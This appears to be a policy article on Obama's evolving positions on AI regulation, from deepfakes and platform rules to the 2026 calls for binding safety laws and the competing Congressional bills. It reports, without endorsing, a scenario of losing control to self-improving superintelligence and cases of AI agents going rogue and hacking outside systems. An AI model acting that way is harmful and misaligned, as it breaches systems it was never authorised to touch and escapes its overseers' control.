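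He was less definite about Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He was not convinced that Congress should repeal it, but he wanted lawmakers to consider changes, including whether to hold platforms to a higher standard of care for the advertising they carry. Treating advertisements differently has some logic, because a platform takes money for each one and can check it before it runs. Obama did not explain what the higher standard would require.

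The speech emphasized regulation more than his administration's AI report had in 2016, when officials preferred to adapt existing rules. "Regulation has to be part of the answer," Obama said, although he acknowledged that industry standards might replace it in some cases. He also wanted schools to teach children how to check a source, and technology companies to help pay for local news.

### The free-speech objection

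The First Amendment stops the US government from restricting most speech, including most false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a law journal article, cites the legal scholar Marc Blitz, who argues that this protection presumably covers deepfakes, though he thinks the government may still regulate some of them. The free-speech group FIRE opposes any general exception for misinformation because officials could use it to suppress criticism of themselves.

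At Stanford, Obama agreed with most of this. He called himself "pretty close to a First Amendment absolutist", said that the usual remedy for bad speech is good speech, and rejected China's approach of telling people what they may publish. But he said that the First Amendment restrains the state, and that companies such as Facebook already decide what their users see. He wanted the public to know how the companies made those decisions.

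In *Absolute Nonsense*, law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) did not believe Obama and accused him of having supported censorship for years, including efforts at the United Nations to criminalize criticism of religion. This is mainly a complaint about Obama's record and doesn't show what is wrong with letting a regulator inspect an algorithm.

A better objection to part of the Stanford plan concerns the First Amendment. Obama is right that a company may remove posts without violating it, but if the government orders the removal, the government is restricting speech and the amendment applies. His inspection proposal mostly avoids this problem, since a company could disclose how its ranking works without changing any posts. But he also said that regulation should slow "the spread of harmful content", which requires someone to decide what content is harmful. Unlike a meat inspector testing for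 salmonella, officials would have no laboratory test for whether a political claim is misleading, and they may belong to the party it attacks.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the order's subjects, including security, privacy, civil rights, workers and competition.

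The order's strictest rules required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one, how they were protecting it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The initial threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations during training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the sharing of test results for models that pose serious risks among the main new requirements. Companies did not need permission to release a model, and the order did not say what would happen if the results were bad. The order was weaker still on deepfakes, since it told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labeling AI-generated material but left private companies free to ignore that guidance.

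Obama published a statement of support the same day, which Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order* reproduces. He welcomed the reporting requirement and asked Congress to fund the work. He accepted that much of the attention would go to extreme risks, but thought other problems, such as the loss of a shared basis of facts, could be far more common. He also compared AI with social media. A small group of people had made most of the decisions about social media with almost no oversight, he wrote, and much of the damage had been done by the time the harm was clear.

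He had also helped Biden in private. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023), their offices confirmed that the two discussed AI by phone and over lunch in June 2023. At Biden's request, Obama then joined conversations with the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. He also helped with an agreement in which AI companies promised to test new models before release. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*, summarizing a report by NBC News, adds that aides could not recall Biden turning to Obama on a major policy before.

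Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported for ABC News that Obama met industry leaders and raised bias, discrimination and national security with them. He also discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Aides to the two presidents supplied most of these details and had reason to present the work as important and harmonious. The reports show that Obama gave advice and used his contacts, but they do not identify any provision he wrote or changed, so "helped draft" may be too strong.

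The order lasted less than fifteen months before Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because Congress had never turned the reporting requirement into law. Obama himself called for binding safety laws in September 2026.

### The *Decoder* interview

Patel interviewed Obama for his podcast *Decoder* a few hours after Biden signed the order. The Verge wrote in the show notes that Patel wanted to talk to Obama the constitutional law professor more than Obama the politician.

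Obama began by saying he had commissioned John Holdren and John Podesta to study AI, which led to a big report in his last year. This was slightly inaccurate, because Podesta's study was a separate one on big data that came out in 2014.

Obama's plan for regulating AI resembled his proposal for social media. He said the companies building the most advanced models should disclose their safety procedures and tests, and somebody independent should check the results. He thought existing laws could handle some uses, such as those in medicine, while other problems would need new rules. The rules would have to change as the models changed, so the government needed to hire people who understood them. He argued that good standards help business, because customers buy food and electrical goods more readily when they trust that the products are safe. He said some people had warned that airbags would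 kill the automobile, but airbags made cars safer and became cheaper over time.

The comparison supports having some rules, but airbags were easier to regulate because engineers could crash a car and measure the injury to a dummy. Obama acknowledged that developers were not entirely sure what their models were doing, and that the companies admitted their tests might not yet be good enough. An independent inspector would have had the same difficulty in 2023.

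Patel asked whether large AI companies wanted regulation in order to keep out competitors. Obama thought the suspicion was reasonable, but said the executives he had talked to showed "genuine humility" about the power of their models. One had compared the technology to electricity. He believed they also had a commercial reason to avoid a disaster that could ruin the industry. A company that sincerely fears an accident may still prefer rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Obama mentioned the worry that regulation would favor closed systems over open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but he did not say how he would prevent that.

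Patel then turned to personalized feeds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had just predicted that AI would create or edit more of what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Obama disliked feeds that only confirm what people already believe, but doubted that the government could write good rules against them. He hoped companies would offer alternatives and users would choose them. He mentioned that his daughters had grown bored with almost every social media app, though this is weak evidence of a market for alternatives. In his Stanford speech, he had said companies have an incentive to keep such feeds because they profit from holding people's attention.

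Patel asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train models on authors' work without paying. Obama, a best-selling author, expected writers and artists to win some protection through lawsuits and regulation, and called the effect on AI development a "speed bump". He did not say whether he thought such training was lawful or fair.

Patel pointed out that people have long altered pictures in Photoshop without a legal duty to label them, and asked how the government could now require labels on AI images. Obama did not expect one rule to cover every case. He thought a 13-year-old girl should have more protection from deepfakes than he does, because she is a private child and he is a public figure, whom American law gives people wide freedom to ridicule. He also wanted the law to treat political satire differently from cyberbullying.

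These distinctions work well for his two examples but are less helpful when a fake of a public figure is cruel or fraudulent. An expert interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026) noted that the pornography that circulated about Marie Antoinette before the French Revolution was also political. The expert suggested that the law should generally act when people distribute sexual material, not when they make it and keep it private. A fake recording of a candidate, released the night before an election, is also a hard case because it concerns a public figure but isn't satire if its maker wants voters to believe it. At Stanford, Obama had called the consequences for elections frightening, but he did not tell Patel what rule should apply. In later remarks published by the Obama Foundation, he still named deepfakes among the things a public regulatory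 structure should prevent.

Patel also asked who should be responsible for harmful fakes: the person who makes one, the company that supplies the tool, or the platform that distributes it. Obama said only that "we're gonna have to sort out" how to divide responsibility. The choice matters in practice because each party may be hard to hold responsible. The maker may be anonymous or abroad, a toolmaker cannot foresee every use, and Section 230 may protect the platform.

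Patel pressed hardest on the First Amendment. Obama replied that the United States has never had completely free speech, since it bans child pornography, for example, and that courts allow some limits on the time, place and manner of speech. The second point doesn't help him much, because a rule against deceptive deepfakes depends on their content. Limits on time, place and manner, like a rule against loudspeakers at night, generally have to apply regardless of what a speaker says.

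Obama also said that platforms can't claim to be passive carriers, like a telephone company, while selling advertisers their power to choose what people see. Patel answered that this makes regulation harder, because if platforms make editorial choices as a newspaper does, the First Amendment protects those choices. He also worried that lawmakers were regulating speech indirectly, for instance through copyright, to avoid admitting it. Obama called for a broader public debate about principles.

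The Supreme Court had found a way around the problem for radio and television in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it let the government require broadcasters to present opposing views because they used scarce public airwaves. The internet has no such shortage. Obama agreed that it would need "a different kind of hook", but did not suggest one. He said that public ownership of the airwaves had really been another way of saying that broadcasting affects everybody. But newspapers affect everybody too, and in 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let Florida force them to print replies from candidates they had criticized.

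## How dangerous does Obama think advanced AI is, and what does he want done?

Obama's view of more powerful AI systems has changed more than his view of problems with existing AI, such as deepfakes and personalized feeds. In 2016 he told his security advisers not to worry much yet about machines taking over. In September 2026 he warned of a "potential catastrophe" and asked Washington for laws.

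### The *Wired* interview

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and, according to MIT News, chose to talk with Joi Ito about AI. They met in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August 2016, with Scott Dadich moderating. The magazine published the conversation on the day Obama's officials released their main AI report.

Obama said that specialized AI had been "seeping into our lives" in medicine, transport and the electricity supply, and that people didn't notice because popular culture had taught them to expect something else. General AI was a lower priority for him. Futurism quotes him directing his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry about hostile groups using AI to break into computer systems. He saw defending against them as an extension of the government's existing cybersecurity work,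 though the attackers would be much more capable.

Ito may have expected general AI sooner. Madanapalle (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, wrote that he believed it could arrive in as little as ten years. That is a reporter's paraphrase, and Ito may have been describing what other people thought.

Obama and Ito were closer on the question of values. Obama gave the example of a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. The manufacturer has to decide in advance, for every car it sells, what a human driver would decide in an instant. "Who's setting up those rules?" Obama asked. Ito thought the question was too big for computer scientists alone, and wanted lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to help build society's values into AI.

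Obama said regulation should change as a technology matures. While the technology is young, the government should use "a relatively light touch" and invest heavily in research. Later, agencies have to fit it into existing rules, and the government needs to be "involved a little bit more" so that those rules reflect widely shared values. This account doesn't specify how to tell when AI has reached the second stage.

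Ito said that academics with some government help would probably have led this kind of research in the past, but that companies now owned most of the billion-dollar labs. Obama regretted that the country had become less committed to basic research. A government that pays for research can attach conditions, but it has much less influence over labs that don't need its money. Private control of AI later became one of Obama's main reasons for wanting regulation.

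### Why his officials did not plan for superintelligence

In the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's report, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it very unlikely that general AI would arrive within 20 years, or by 2036. Expert forecasts at the time ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and the council distrusted predictions that it would come soon. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The council also doubted that narrow AI would lead to general AI, because each application seemed to need its own methods.

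The council did describe how superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, might arise. People could ask a capable AI to design a better one, which would design a better one still, and so on. In the worst case, people would lose control of the AI and die out. The council thought this far from certain, since progress might stay gradual even after machines surpassed human ability.

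The council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It wanted agencies to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and to fund research on the long-term ones. It reasoned that work on the smaller problems would build the skills to handle the larger ones, and concluded that concern about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

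The argument works if the best policies are the same in both cases. Suppose the fears are justified with probability p, and that a strict law would then remove a fraction r of an expected harm L. If the law costs c, it is worth passing when p × r × L is greater than c. In 2016 r was close to zero, because nobody knew how to build such a machine and so could not write a useful rule for it. The council could therefore reach its conclusion even if L was enormous.

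The 20-year forecast still has a decade to run, but the reasoning behind it now looks weak, because the "broad chasm" that the council saw between narrow and general AI has mostly closed. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems, draft contracts and search computer systems for flaws, often working for hours without help. Developers did not need a separate method for each task. These models still do worse than experts at some open-ended work, so they do not clearly count as general AI.

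The policy argument is weaker too, because r is no longer close to zero. A few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, now do the work that would worry a cautious government, and inspectors could visit them. The best policies now also depend more on which risks a government takes seriously. A government concerned only with today's harms might audit hiring software and prosecute fraud. One that takes superintelligence seriously might also want to approve new models before release, or limit how quickly labs use AI to build better AI. If the fears are wrong, such limits would needlessly delay useful products and medical research, so p now matters a lot. The council was still right that some measures, such as better computer security, make sense either way.

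Obama's own advice about security has held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) credited Mythos with shifting the politics of AI regulation in Washington and abroad. But Obama assumed that a hostile person would direct attacks. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went rogue and hacked into outside systems. In those cases, protecting computers and keeping control of AI are largely the same problem.

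### A faster technology in private hands

By his 2023 *Decoder* interview, Obama wanted independent checks on AI companies' safety tests. In 2025, at Hamilton College and later on X, he stressed how fast AI was advancing. Both times he was talking mainly about work, and he did not warn about losing control of AI.

Obama went further in conversations with young leaders from his foundation's programs, before his public intervention in September 2026. According to the Obama Foundation, he told them that AI would be more disruptive than social media and that the next five to ten years would bring bigger economic changes than the public understood. He also said he had "not yet seen the kind of effective regulatory framework" that could guide AI.

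His main reason, which Ito had raised in 2016, was that AI is very expensive to develop and private companies control it. Governments had helped pay for earlier technologies, including the internet, and so had some say in them from the start. Obama wanted a public regulatory structure to steer AI toward things people need, so that it would not benefit only "a few wealthy corporations". He also asked the young leaders to campaign on a short list of issues that the public would recognize: lost jobs, safeguards to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions, and watermarks that distinguish real material from fakes. The agents were a new concern.

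### September 2026

Obama entered the debate after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote, in a widely shared post, that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* as saying that public anxiety had peaked after the post, and that AI was a rare issue on which many Republican and Democratic voters agreed.

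At a private fundraiser in Manhattan on September 10, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, asked Obama how Democrats in Congress should approach AI. Reuters reported that Obama called it "moving very fast in private hands" and said it could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He said he was not a "doomer", a term for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. He thought AI would speed up the search for new drugs if the country did get on top of it.

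Most of his advice was political. He said that if Democrats won the House in November and Jeffries became speaker, they should prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI. He wanted them to be able to tell voters their plans for safety and for protecting children, and to work out what to do if many more people could not find full-time work. He also wanted the party's 2028 presidential candidates to have "a very clear plan" for both safety and the economy, but he did not present a plan of his own.

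His office released a transcript of the exchange, so he evidently wanted it to be public. Сизов (2026), in *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian account of the *New York Times* report, adds that Obama had offered to act as a sounding board for AI executives and had spoken with Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Jeffries agreed with Obama that AI required decisive action and accused Republicans of abandoning their responsibility to govern.

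On September 12, Amodei said the industry should slow its work on more capable models so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed giving independent evaluators access to the leading companies and their models, and developing shared safety standards for the companies. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favorably.

Obama published his statement on X on Monday, September 14. According to 710 WOR's *Obama Calls For Federal AI Regulation* (2026), he found it encouraging that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But he did not think tech leaders alone should decide the technology's future. "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough," he wrote, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*. He asked leaders in Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" to deal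 with safety, prepare for AI's effects on jobs and children, and spread its benefits widely. He also wanted the United States to lead in setting global safety standards.

There is good reason to want laws even when the companies promise to behave, because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Without a law, each lab has to trust the others to keep their promises too. A law can hold all of them to the same rule and penalize any that break it. But lawmakers still have to decide what a safe model is and how to test for it, and Obama acknowledged in 2023 that the companies were not sure their own tests were adequate.

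Obama wrote that "we can't stuff AI back in a box" but that people can "collectively determine how it's developed and how it's used", which also answers his 2016 question about who sets the rules for a self-driving car. He did not call for an end to AI development. He also did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, or endorse the claim that AI might cause human extinction, in either set of remarks as the press reported them. He seems to consider the danger serious enough to justify new laws now, and to expect large benefits if the laws are good.

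His position is more consistent than it looks. In 2016 he said the government should do more as a technology matured, and AI has matured a great deal since then. The larger change is in the kind of rule he wants. His officials started from existing regulations for products such as cars and drones, whereas in his 2026 statement he asked for new laws on AI itself.

### The replies

President Donald Trump had rejected the case for a slowdown the day before Obama's statement, in response to reporters' questions. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about things that would not happen. 710 WOR reports that he also said the only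 control AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

The argument about China has some merit. If a law slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, China may catch up without anyone being safer. But the argument assumes that the main danger is an enemy with better AI. If the danger is that developers lose control of their own systems, being ahead of China doesn't protect anyone from an accident at an American company, and racing leaves less time for testing.

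Obama's request for world standards partly answers Trump, since a rule that also covered Chinese labs would not give them an advantage, but it would need China's agreement. There was a small sign of progress in May 2026, when Fortune reported that the United States had apparently agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI safety. According to Pekingnology, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Bessent and Obama therefore both want the United States to set the standard, and the administration's bigger disagreement with Obama is over binding rules for American companies at home.

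Other conservatives questioned Obama's motives. Welborn (2026), in *Hmmm*, a short HotAir post, said AI was exactly the sort of thing Democrats would want to control. The New American's earlier article, *Obama Wades Into AI Debate as Democrats Promote Greater Control*, claimed that Democrats wanted to use AI against their political rivals. Its evidence included a federal grant for software to find "implicit bias" in social media posts. The grant has little bearing on whether the government should test dangerous models. Still, an agency that can block a model could use that power to influence the model's output about politics, and at Stanford in 2022 Obama had called for regulation to slow the spread of harmful content. A law that limited the agency to specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, would reduce that risk.

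Critics on the left had a different suspicion. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. They also argued that the government could use laws it already had. The companies' finances may well affect their motives, but they aren't evidence of whether the models are dangerous. Relying on existing law is close to the approach Obama's own officials took in 2016. It is a reasonable answer to fraud or unfair competition, but less convincing for a catastrophe, because many existing laws let the government punish a company only after it has caused harm.

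Sargent (2026) thought most Democrats had roughly the right position but argued for it too narrowly to convey what was at stake (*The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, *The New Republic*). Obama's advice at the fundraiser is open to the same criticism because much of it was about jobs and children. Those subjects may be easier to campaign on, but they would not by themselves justify giving the government power to stop a model's release.

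### The accord and the bills

Trump's policy was already less hands-off than his remarks in Ireland implied. Semafor reported that earlier in 2026 he had signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release. On September 29, two weeks after Obama's statement, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, including today's.

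Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the pact left companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama, so he is not a neutral critic, but later details support part of his complaint. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month later.

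The accord includes some of the outside checking that Obama asked for in 2023, but not the legally binding rules he demanded in 2026.

Congress had plenty of proposals for such rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described Democrats putting forward competing ideas in early October, partly in case they won both chambers. Some feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their own before the new Congress met. By December 4 there were three major proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much further they go:

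| Proposal | Legal force | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None; companies volunteer | Companies hire their own auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if Congress passes it | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Binding if Congress passes it | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Binding if Congress passes it | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

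All three bills come closer than the accord to what Obama wants, because the government could stop a company that refused to cooperate. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, has the clearest safeguard, since a company would have to get approval first. It also depends most heavily on good tests, because a regulator that cannot recognize a dangerous model will either approve it or hold up safe ones. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, fits Obama's request less well because it would let the government act against a dangerous model without first setting a binding standard for every model.

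None of the three had become law by early December. They would not override stronger state laws, but the legislative framework that Trump's administration published in March would. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the speed Obama described to Jeffries. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Obama welcomed the companies' call to slow down, but press accounts of his September remarks do not show him asking for such a legal limit.
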